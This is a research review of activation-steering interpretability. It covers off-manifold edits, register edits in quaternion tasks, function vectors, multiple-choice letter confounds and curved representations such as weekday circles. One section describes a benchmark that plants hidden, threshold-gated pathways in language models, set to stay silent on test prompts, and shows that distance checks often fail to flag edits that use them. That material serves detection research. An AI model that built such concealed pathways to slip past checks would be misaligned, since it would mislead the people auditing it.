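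Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations and checking whether the effect remains. B₁ + v moves to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of zero, so the effect disappears. B₂ + v moves to the same point and also loses its effect, even though it had worked through unit 1 at a value that A₁ produces naturally. In this network, the test therefore doesn't distinguish between the two edits.

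A pernicious departure can also cause a dormant change in behaviour, which appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an additional input from the context. When this input is 0.9, the unedited network never chooses C, but once v has activated unit 3, it classifies B₁ as C instead of A. An experiment that used only lower context values would miss this side effect.

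How much a departure matters depends on the claim. The claim that adding v is enough to produce class A doesn't depend on which unit produces the effect. But the result for B₁ does not support the claim that v changes the quantity the network normally uses to recognise class A. Even a harmless departure can mislead someone studying a single layer, because a change that later layers cancel may still alter what that layer computes.

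### Is a small distance reassuring?

Some researchers answer the off-manifold objection by showing that their edited activations stay close to natural ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B at the line break after an answer. Their steering vector was the mean activation for high-confidence answers minus the mean for low-confidence answers. The model then stated higher confidence when they added the vector and lower confidence when they subtracted it.

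By Kumaran and colleagues' own figures, the stronger of their two main doses took activations outside natural variation, although they describe the edits as within it. At the weaker dose, the cosine between the edited and unedited activations was 0.999, which is typical of pairs of natural activations at that token. At the stronger dose, it was 0.992 to 0.994, a turn of 6 or 7 degrees, while 95% of natural pairs had a cosine of at least 0.998, a difference of about 4 degrees or less.

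Steering at the next token moved the activation about as far as steering at the line break but had no effect on stated confidence, so the effect at the line break was not a general reaction to disturbance. Later layers could still have a pathway that responds to unusual values at the line break but not at the next token.

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports similar measures for a model that plans round trips, with a cosine of 0.97 at strength 5 and 0.90 at strength 10. Such figures measure how far an edit moved an activation, but they don't show which later units responded to it.

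### A benchmark with planted pathways

To test whether distance can identify pernicious edits, researchers need cases where they already know which edits are pernicious. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the models chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they chose "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

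A planted unit takes the input x to a later MLP and computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, by 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. The unit is therefore silent on all these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. If an edit pushes u·x one standard deviation past the threshold, the unit changes the log-odds between the two answers by about 3. Each configuration had 24 such units. Half used directions along which natural inputs vary a great deal, and half used directions along which they hardly vary.

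The pathways had four designs. In the first three, the planted units affected the output directly, drove one existing neuron, or drove 64 existing neurons. In each of these, at least one unit visibly went outside its natural range. In the fourth, the planted units drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unnatural.

Liu and Chen then ran each edit with the planted pathways on and off. If the edit produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. They ran 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations. The edits included whole-activation patches, DAS patches and mean-difference edits at strengths of up to 5, where 1 is the natural difference between the two classes.

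Each detection method was scored by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across models and tasks.

| Test | Some unit leaves its range | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
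| Clamping later units | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the gender task, distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and design, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that planted pathways let small edits change the decision, while genuine successes often need larger edits. Distance scored higher, from 0.53 to 0.84, when they included failed edits and used it to identify edits that depended mainly on a planted pathway. Larger departures from natural activations therefore tended to activate the planted pathways more, but this did not help in judging the successful edits, which are the ones researchers interpret.

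The below-chance scores may partly reflect the low thresholds. If real hidden pathways need a much larger push, distance could be a better guide to them. But nobody knows the thresholds of a real model's hidden pathways in advance, so a small distance can't rule them out.

### Clamping later units

In their own test, Liu and Chen examine what happens after the edit. They record the range of each later MLP neuron across natural runs that give the same answer as the edited run, excluding the top and bottom 0.1% of values. They then repeat the edited run while clamping every neuron to its range, so that a value above the range is lowered to the top of the range. Their measure, the Hidden-Pathway Contribution, is the amount by which clamping weakens the edited answer, divided by the median strength of the model's natural answers.

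For example, suppose natural answers have a median log-odds of 4 and an edited run gives its answer with log-odds of 5. If clamping lowers the log-odds to −1, the answer reverses, and the contribution is the drop of 6 divided by the median of 4, or 1.5. If clamping changes nothing, the contribution is zero, however far the edited activation is from natural ones.

Clamping also distinguishes the two edits in the four-entry example. Unit 3 is always zero for natural class A inputs, so clamping it removes the whole effect for B₁ + v. The score for B₂ + v stays at 0.25 because unit 1 is within its natural range.

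The scores of 0.82 to 1.00 come from designs that suit the test, because the planted units affect the output directly and clamping switches them off, which is nearly the operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen describe these designs as a sanity check and regard the fourth design as the informative one. In the fourth, clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Projecting later activations onto nearby natural ones before clamping raised most scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but the score on the gender task in Qwen reached only 0.48.

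Individual results were also unstable. In a rerun of one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the score for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Pooling all the GPT-2 gender configurations, instead of averaging their separate scores, gave scores of 0.68 to 0.77 for the first three designs. The averages are therefore better evidence that clamping beats distance than of how accurate clamping would be in any one experiment.

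### Trained edits find the planted pathways

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways, it often found those pathways. On the gender task with the first three designs, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on a planted pathway. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen.

They also trained DAS on the unmodified models and then applied the directions in the models with planted pathways, at 0.2 to 4 times the size of an ordinary patch. On the gender task, 31–77% of the successful patches still depended mainly on the planted pathways. A direction can therefore activate these pathways even when training could not have selected for them. Liu and Chen do not report the results by patch size, so it is unclear how much of this came from the oversized patches. They also give no separate results for mean-difference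 edits in models with planted pathways, which would be the most relevant to ordinary steering.

In GPT-2, a training penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of DAS successes that depended on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5% on the gender task, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help when DAS was barred from the main directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

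### How common is the problem in ordinary models?

The planted pathways show what can go wrong. To estimate how often it does, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted the successful edits with a contribution above 1, meaning that unnatural activity in later units supplied more than a typical natural margin. The share was 0 to 0.2% for mean-difference edits, depending on the model and task, zero for whole-activation patches, and at most 0.8% for DAS.

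The test flagged more successes when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. In Qwen, with one of the main directions of variation excluded, it flagged 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task. With four excluded, it flagged 47 of 155 and 8 of 69. All the flagged successes were at the final token, where the test flagged no mean-difference edits. The flagged edits pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because no label can confirm them without a planted pathway, and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

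In Pythia-6.9B, the same restricted search had 2,232 successes with one direction excluded, and the test flagged none of them. An edit that works outside the main directions therefore does not necessarily use a hidden pathway. The model may spread the genuine signal over many directions, as Wu and colleagues argued in their reply to Makelov and colleagues.

The low rates are evidence only about pathways the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, it flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when some unit left its natural range, but never more than 2.6% when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. For mean-difference edits on the gender task in Pythia-1.4B, it flagged 0.1%. If it catches 2.6% of in-range cases, as it did in that model, the true rate could be about 4%. In most of the other settings, it caught so few in-range cases that the observed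 rates set no useful limit on the true rate.

The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other tokens. Its tasks are simple choices between two words, while steering studies often target free-form behaviour such as flattery or refusal.

### What this means for steering

A steering result can be valid even if the edit moves activations outside their natural range, because the unnatural part of the edit may do nothing, or may damage the text without causing the intended effect. Luo, Feng and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility. They trained a diffusion model on a billion activations and used it to move steered activations back towards the natural range by adding noise and then removing it. In Llama models, this made the text more fluent at the same level of steering effect, for sentiment, personas and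 sparse-autoencoder features. If the effect had depended entirely on the unnatural part of the edit, the correction should have removed it. However, the researchers corrected activations only where they steered, so the result does not show which later units produce the remaining effect.

Leaving the natural range still matters when steering works. The reassuring figure of 0–0.2% comes from mean-difference edits of at most five times the natural difference, and about two times on average. It is weak evidence about vectors 26 or 77 times as long as a natural change, or about the large doses in the OLMo story experiment. Researchers who use such doses to support a claim about the model's normal mechanism would need to run a downstream test at those doses. They should also test each sign separately, since a hidden pathway can produce most of the rise and none of the fall, as it did for A₁.

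## Did steering change the value the model computes from, or only push its answer?

Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 10 and the next instruction is to add 3. If an edit changes the stored total to 12, the model should write 15. An edit that only makes "15" more likely would have the same result. To tell them apart, we can keep the edit and change the instruction to "add 5". The first edit should now produce 17, while the second should still favour 15. A dose-response curve for a single instruction can't distinguish the two edits.

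Shih, Winnicki and Darve ran such a test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They first trained a model in which an edit does change a stored value, then examined whether ordinary steering vectors work the same way.

### An edit that changes the stored value

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. In one version of the task, we can write the eight states as 1, i, j, k and their negatives, which multiply by the rules for quaternions: i·j = k but j·i = −k, and i·k = −j. Each move multiplies the current state from the left. Starting from 1, the moves i, j, i give

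i·1 = i, then j·i = −k, then i·(−k) = j

The letter depends only on which moves have occurred, but the sign also depends on their order. For example, i followed by j gives −k, while j followed by i gives k. So the model has to track the sign as it goes. A second version uses the eight symmetries of a square, where one part of the state again depends on order.

Shih and colleagues edited the layer 12 activation at the token where the model's written trace gives the current sign. They had computed the average activation there for each state from other sequences. To change −k to k, they took the difference between the two states' averages and added only the part that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. They built this subspace, which they call a register, from such differences. The written trace still showed −k. If the next move is i, a model that computes from the edited value should next give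 a negative sign, since i·k = −j, rather than the positive sign of i·(−k) = j.

The next sign matched the edited state in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the square version. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or outside the register, gave about 2%. Flipping the sign of a state always flips the sign of the next one, so an edit with no effect would score near zero, not 50%.

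These figures could still reflect a push towards one particular sign, so the next test varied the move. With the state edited to k, the next sign should be minus if the move is i (i·k = −j) but plus if the move is j (j·k = i). A fixed push could be right for only one of these moves. In cases where two moves required different signs, the model chose the correct sign for the actual move more often than the opposite sign, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the square version, so it was right about 79% and 84% of the time.

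An activation might also carry the result the model was about to write in the run it came from. To check this, Shih and colleagues copied in an activation from a real run that had reached the edited state but was about to continue differently. The model followed its own next move in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 90% in the square version, and followed the other run's continuation in the rest. A second model, Mistral-7B, did better still, with its next sign matching the edited state in 93% and 94% of cases and gaps of 84 to 89 points in the two controls.

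Shih and colleagues also looked for where the model reads the sign. They measured the share of cases in which the model's prediction followed the edited state, minus the share in which it followed the original. In the quaternion version, removing one attention connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next sign, cut this difference from 0.595 to 0.035. Removing the matching connection from the letter token left it at 0.59. In the square version, no single connection mattered as much, but removing four together cut the difference by 69% on average.

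Editing one dimension of the register was enough to produce the effect in the quaternion model, and editing two was enough in the square model. So the quaternion model uses the sign as a variable, and the sign lies along one direction. The edit that showed this is a form of steering, because it adds a difference of means at its natural length, so steering can change the value a model computes from.

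The edit worked only after training on written intermediate steps. The sign was perfectly readable at the edited token in every model, including the one without fine-tuning, because the sign is written in the token itself. But in models trained only to give the final answer, agreement stayed at chance after the edit. The experiment shows that training on written intermediate steps can create an editable variable, but not that ordinary models keep similar variables for traits such as flattery.

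When the fine-tuned model wrote its own trace, the edit still redirected the next sign in 66% of cases in the quaternion version and 90% in the square version. Later states also tended to follow the edited branch, but this adds little evidence, because the redirected state was by then in the text and the model could read it there.

### The same answer from a different edit

Shih and colleagues then built a more conventional steering vector for the quaternion model, using function vectors, which average the outputs of a few influential attention heads. They subtracted the average output of five heads for one sign from their average output for the other, and multiplied the difference by eight. Adding the vector was meant to change the sign one way, and subtracting it to change the sign the other way. Steering with this vector produced the intended next sign in 64% of new cases.

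The researchers steered this variable in both directions and already knew its location. Yet the cosine between the steering vector and the register edit was only 0.254, and 6–13% of the vector's squared length was inside the register. Shih and colleagues conclude that the vector does not write directly to the register, though they allow that later layers might convert it into a register value.

A simpler possibility is that the part of the steering edit inside the register produces the whole effect, even though most of the vector lies outside it. The steering edit was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, so its component along the register edit was about 2.19 × 0.254 = 0.56 times as long as that edit. This would move the activation just past the midpoint between the averages for the two signs. Steering with the part inside the register removed would show whether this is right.

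### Does a function vector recreate the natural activation?

For ordinary language tasks, nobody knows the stored value or the rule for updating it, so Shih and colleagues used a weaker test. They gave a model ten worked examples of a task, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", followed by a new word. A shuffled version of the prompt paired the same outputs with the wrong inputs. If a function vector puts the model into the state that correct examples produce, copying the activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one should also work, and so should adding a vector no longer than the difference between the two prompts' activations.

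They tested one task in each of two models, with 64 new prompts per task. To compute the score, they measured the gain in log-odds of the right answer over an alternative, then divided it by the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activation at the final token at every remaining layer.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, all remaining layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
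| Function vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural difference, stretched to the function vector's length | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

Both predictions failed. The function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural difference and had large effects, but the natural activation at that layer had almost no effect. In the earlier equal-length comparisons, the effect was specific to the right vector only in Llama.

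The one-layer patch may have failed because it changed only the final token, so later layers could still read the shuffled examples at the earlier ones. The heads that supplied the function vectors also appear to be in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, while the researchers added the vectors at blocks 7 and 8. At that depth, even the correct prompt's activation would not yet contain those heads' output. The vector might supply early what the model normally produces later. Shih and colleagues accept that a task state could exist at another layer or token, or be spread over several.

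The natural-length result also needs careful interpretation, because a shorter vector should have a smaller effect under any mechanism. In Qwen, dividing 0.544 by 77 gives 0.007, which is what the experiment found. In Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, which is within the margin of error. These results therefore don't show that the vectors work only when they are oversized.

A supplementary experiment nevertheless suggests that the response is nonlinear. Removing the part of each vector along the gradient left the effects at 0.55 and 0.80. If the response were linear, they would have fallen to zero. Shih and colleagues do not rely on this comparison because the lengths of some vectors missed a preset tolerance by about one part in 10,000.

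They also tried cancelling the vector by adding it at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one, which left in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. They did this with 14 vectors from four word tasks. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they delayed the subtraction until blocks 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama, so the intermediate layers had apparently not turned the vector into a lasting task state. However, a stored variable that later layers read only once, near the end, would give the same result. In the quaternion task, the model reads the sign at layer 22, so cancelling the register edit at layer 18 would presumably remove its effect too.

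In a last experiment, the models chose between two arbitrary labels, and the prompt determined which one stood for the correct answer. A vector that carried a general signal for "the correct answer" should favour whichever label is correct. The reported averages imply that steering changed Qwen's preference for label 0 over label 1 by −1.41 when label 0 was correct and by −0.78 when label 1 was, so the vectors favoured label 1 either way. In Llama, the changes were −0.03 and +0.48, slightly in favour of the wrong label in both cases. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%.

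This rules out a general signal for correctness. It is weaker evidence against a state such as "translate into Spanish", which gives no reason to prefer either label. Shih and colleagues chose a single task and layer for each model because steering worked well there, so the difference in specificity between the models may come from the tasks.

### Pushing the output words directly

A steering vector can change a model's answer even if it has no effect on what the intermediate layers compute, because whatever part of it reaches the output step changes the word scores directly, as in the last-layer calculation of Park and colleagues. If that part raises the score of "yes" relative to "no", steering in both directions would give a nearly straight dose-response curve even if the model had no variable for agreement.

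The function vectors in Qwen and Llama did not work like this. Adding them after the last block, where only the output step remains, had effects of −0.03 and 0.06. But output words seem to matter in many cases. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa built 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "metal" or "wood". Billa applied the model's output step to the activations at each layer and counted how often the right word ranked first. This score, taken at the best layer, predicted how far steering could raise the probability of a target word, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

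Steering did not always work at layers where a probe could read the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, probes identified the answer with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.35 at the layer where steering worked best. Steering with a vector from London to Paris at layer 13 of 26 did not change how the model continued "Big Ben is located in", but at layer 22 the model continued with "the heart of Paris, France".

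Billa explains this by treating the output step as roughly additive, so the scores for h + v are about the scores for h plus the scores for v alone. Billa then applied the output step to each vector alone. For the vector between Europe and Asia, the target word ranked third out of about 256,000, and steering worked well. For the vector between even and odd numbers, the target word ranked below 13,000th, and steering hardly changed the answer.

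Part of the correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in the two weakest cases but stayed above 0.8 in the Qwen and Llama models. Measuring success by the probability of one particular word also favours vectors that act on that word. And steering can work without alignment with the output, since *Steerable but Not Decodable* found function vectors that steered well where the output step recovered nothing. Still, success on one-word answers is often what we would expect if steering only pushed the answer directly.

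### Reassigning the answer letters

Many steering experiments score the letters of multiple-choice answers. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors from such experiments change the model's judgement or the letter it picks. They used short scenarios in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. They built difference-of-means vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. The activations came from just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through each of four models.

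They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant. Suppose a vector is meant to move answers from taboo to expected, and the test prompt now lists A as expected, B as taboo and C as normal. A should gain on B if the vector changes the judgement, while C should gain on A if it pushes the original letters. The table gives average changes in log-odds for three such vectors per model, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

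| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Change following the letters | Change following the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Steering looked very successful under the original assignment of letters to meanings, where the two explanations predict the same result. Under every other assignment, the change followed the letters more than the meanings.

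The two columns are not independent, because a push towards a letter is also a push towards whichever meaning that letter now has. We can roughly separate the letter and meaning effects by assuming that each vector has a letter part and a meaning part, that their effects add, and that each part raises its target as much as it lowers its source. A pure letter push would then average zero in the last column when the test swaps two meanings, and minus half the letter effect when it rotates all three. Solving for both parts and averaging over the five new assignments gives about 3.6 for letters and 1.0 for meanings, which add up to almost exactly the effect under the original assignment. By this estimate, nearly four fifths of the apparent success came from the letters.

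Gao and colleagues also replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and changed the order of the options. The effect depended more on a symbol's place in its series (third for C, Z and 3) than on the row where it appeared. But it was much weaker with the new symbols. In Mistral, it fell from 4.7 with A, B and C to 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with digits, so most of the push was towards the particular letters used to build the vector. Qwen was an exception in this larger experiment, with a change of 2.2 that followed the meanings and 1.5 that followed the symbols.

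The result depended on the layer. When vectors of equal length were added halfway through the network, the effect on meanings was about 0.13 on a probability scale and the effect on letters was 0.07. Three quarters of the way through, the effect on letters was 0.22 and the effect on meanings was close to zero. Another dataset, in which models judged actions to be bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result: the change followed the meanings more than the letters under all five new assignments. The choice of layer may help explain this, because Gao and colleagues had steered three of the four models at an earlier layer for that dataset. On a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, three models followed the letters and Qwen followed the meanings.

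To see how the vectors worked, Gao and colleagues calculated the gradients of the differences between the letters' scores and found a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions that contained most of the gradients. The part of the steering vector in this subspace had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest kept 1.0%. A vector of the same length made by averaging the gradients, without contrasting social judgements, had almost twice the effect of the original.

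The Taylor argument largely predicts the concentration in this subspace for small doses. The concentration would also occur if the model first changed its judgement and then chose a letter to match. The reassigned letters are stronger evidence, because with them a changed judgement and a direct push toward a letter would produce different answers.

Averaging vectors across assignments partly avoids the problem. When Gao and colleagues averaged the vectors from all six assignments and rescaled the result to the original length, the effect under the original assignment fell from 4.62 to 1.26, while the effect on answers written out as words rose from 2.85 to 3.91. The average vector followed meanings more than symbols in three of the four models. So the original contrast contained some information about the judgement, but more about the letters.

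A vector that shifts a model's multiple-choice answers, even when the letters are swapped, may not affect its open answers. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for Llama-2 on both kinds of question. Adding the refusal vector raised the log-odds of the refusing option by 2.8 in the 7B model and 3.8 in the 13B model, and swapping the letters A and B made little difference. But the vector did not make open answers more refusing. Their average score changed by −0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The sycophancy vector did not increase sycophantic choices, but it raised sycophancy in open answers by 1.11 points.

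### Pushing whichever answer was already likely

Changing the letters does not remove every confound. Models usually give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, so a vector built from correct and wrong answers may reflect that probability. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that many directions for correctness, safety and social bias represent this probability. They call all the continuations that lead to an answer its basin, and the total probability of those continuations its mass. If three continuations lead to the answer 12, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the mass of that answer is 0.6.

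The hypothesis predicts that a fixed vector for correctness will strengthen whichever answer the model already favours. Suppose two questions each have one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer has a mass of 0.7 on the first question and 0.3 on the second. A vector that represents correctness should help the correct answer on both questions, whereas one that represents mass should help the correct answer on the first and the wrong answer on the second.

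Yu and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-4B on benchmarks for social bias and safety. They averaged the activation differences between correct and wrong answers and added the resulting vector to the model's activations on new questions. The answer that started out more probable, whether correct or wrong, gained more log-probability than the other. Such a vector would help on questions the model already gets right and hurt on those it gets wrong, which may explain some of the inputs on which Tan and colleagues found that steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

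In every question used to build these vectors, the correct answer was more probable than the wrong one, so the contrast could not separate correctness from probability. Yu and colleagues also built vectors from questions where the wrong answer was more probable, still subtracting wrong from correct. In a two-dimensional projection, these vectors pointed almost opposite to the first set. If correctness had dominated the difference, the two sets should have agreed. However, the projection keeps only the two main axes of variation, so the full vectors may be less opposed. Yu and colleagues also did not subtract the vector in the steering test, so the results don't show whether the effect reverses.

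Their probes support the idea that mass is a strong signal. They trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one with more mass. On new four-choice science questions, one such probe for Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct answer the highest score 78% of the time. A probe trained on the answer pairs with the largest differences in mass reached 79%.

But the activations seem to contain more than probability mass. Yu and colleagues trained two probes to prefer correct answers to mathematics problems. The first was trained on examples where the correct answer was the most likely one, and the second on examples where it was the least likely. On new problems, the first chose the correct answer 79% of the time and the second 71%. If mass had been the only thing to learn, the second probe should have learned to choose unlikely answers and done far worse. A vector built from correct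 and wrong answers may therefore combine correctness with probability. If later layers use the probability part, steering does change a value the model computes from, but not the value the researcher named.

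## What if the variable is real but does not lie along a straight line?

Steering can suggest a variable that the model doesn't use, but it can also lead a researcher to miss one that it does. The model may store the variable's values along a curve, in which case a straight steering vector works only near the point where it is tangent to the curve.

### A week on a circle

Days of the week are the best-studied case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days in order around a circle. To test whether Mistral and Llama 3 8B use such circles, they took prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and changed the activation at the token for the starting day. They moved it to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In early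 layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt containing the other day. Tests of points inside and outside the circle, in one layer of Mistral, suggested that the angle determines which day the model uses.

Suppose a model stores the days of the week on a circle of radius 1, spaced 51.4 degrees apart, and later layers read only the angle. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The tangent at Monday is v = (0, 1), so adding αv moves Monday's activation to (1, α).

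| Dose α | Days moved from Monday | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 4.12 |
| 8 | 1.61 | 8.06 |

A dose of 1.25 turns Monday into Tuesday, and −1.25 turns it into Sunday. The effect is graded and symmetric, but no dose can turn the activation by more than a quarter of the circle, or 1.75 days. The curve flattens as if the response were saturating, but only the geometry limits it. Larger doses also move the activation further off the circle, which is harmless only if later layers ignore the distance from the centre.

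The same vector fails on other days. From Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), a dose of 1 moves the day back by 0.6. Small doses move Sunday, Monday and Tuesday forward and the other four days back, and the average shift over all seven days is zero. A researcher who plotted only the average would conclude that the vector does nothing, even though the model reads the variable correctly on every prompt.

The right edit therefore depends on where the activation starts. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers text-to-image models, gives a formula for this. If γ(z) is the point on the curve for the value z, raising the value by α means adding

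γ(z + α) − γ(z)

On a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, so this difference is αw for every z. Ordinary steering is this special case.

Whether a circle counts as linear depends partly on the definition. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, but non-linear because one dimension is not enough to represent them. For steering with a single vector, the number of dimensions is what matters.

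### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared editing Llama 3.1 8B's activations along straight lines and along curves. The model answered questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?". For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32, reduced the averages to 64 dimensions and drew a smooth curve through them in order.

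Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the square roots of the model's output probabilities, because the straight-line distance between square roots is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The output probabilities for the seven days also form a loop, because the model gives most of its probability to one day and much of the rest to neighbouring days.

Researchers steered the model by replacing its activation with one of 50 points between the average activations for two answers, either along the curve that the activations follow or along a straight line. Both routes have the same endpoints, so adding the full difference between the averages works as well as following the curve to its end, and the routes can be distinguished only at intermediate points. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Along the straight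 line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

On the circle, jumps are likely because the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, where a small movement changes the angle a lot. Five equal steps along that line change the angle by 0.15, 0.54, 1.60, 0.54 and 0.15 days.

In the table, deviation is the accumulated distance between the steered outputs and the curve of natural outputs. The last two columns come from a reverse test.

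| Task | Deviation, curved edit | Deviation, straight edit | R², optimised path | R², straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

For the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. They then measured how closely the path through these activations followed the activation curve. It followed the curve better than a straight line did on every task, though only moderately on the age task.

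This is better evidence than the forward test alone, because the search optimized only for the outputs. In the weekday task, the output probabilities impose about seven conditions on the 32 coordinates that the search could change, so many other paths would have produced the same outputs. But the R² covers only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so it misses any departure from the curve in other directions.

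Layer 28 is also close to the output, and in all four tasks the answer is the variable itself. The activation curve may resemble the output curve because little computation separates them. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they steered outputs directly, and they leave intermediate variables to future work.

### Does the model use the whole curve?

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered around the weekday curve in the same model, but at layer 2. Equal steps along the curve hardly changed the output near each day but changed it sharply between days, like a staircase. At layer 28, the response was smoother, in line with the earlier result.

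Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose activations lie between those of two days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of when a train leaves by at most about a minute, while moving it the same distance in another direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

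Prompts that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not around it. In 32,799 excerpts of web text, the activations formed seven separate clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding words. The circle therefore seems to hold seven states, with nothing meaningful between them. However, the staircase comes partly from the scores of the day names, and a continuous variable might behave differently.

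A model can also represent a variable on a circle without using the circle to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they took the part of the activation that holds the result of a months question and patched it into an ordinary addition problem, the model wrote the sum from the months question in over 60% of cases (sometimes with 100 added) and never wrote a month. This is compatible with the edits by Engels and colleagues, since later layers can read the starting month from a circle and do the addition elsewhere.

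*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that Qwen represents numbers on a curved manifold but compares them using a single straight direction. A curve in the activations therefore doesn't rule out a linear variable, because later layers may read only one component of the curve.

### Graded variables

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous variable, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from such a distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the model's activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve.

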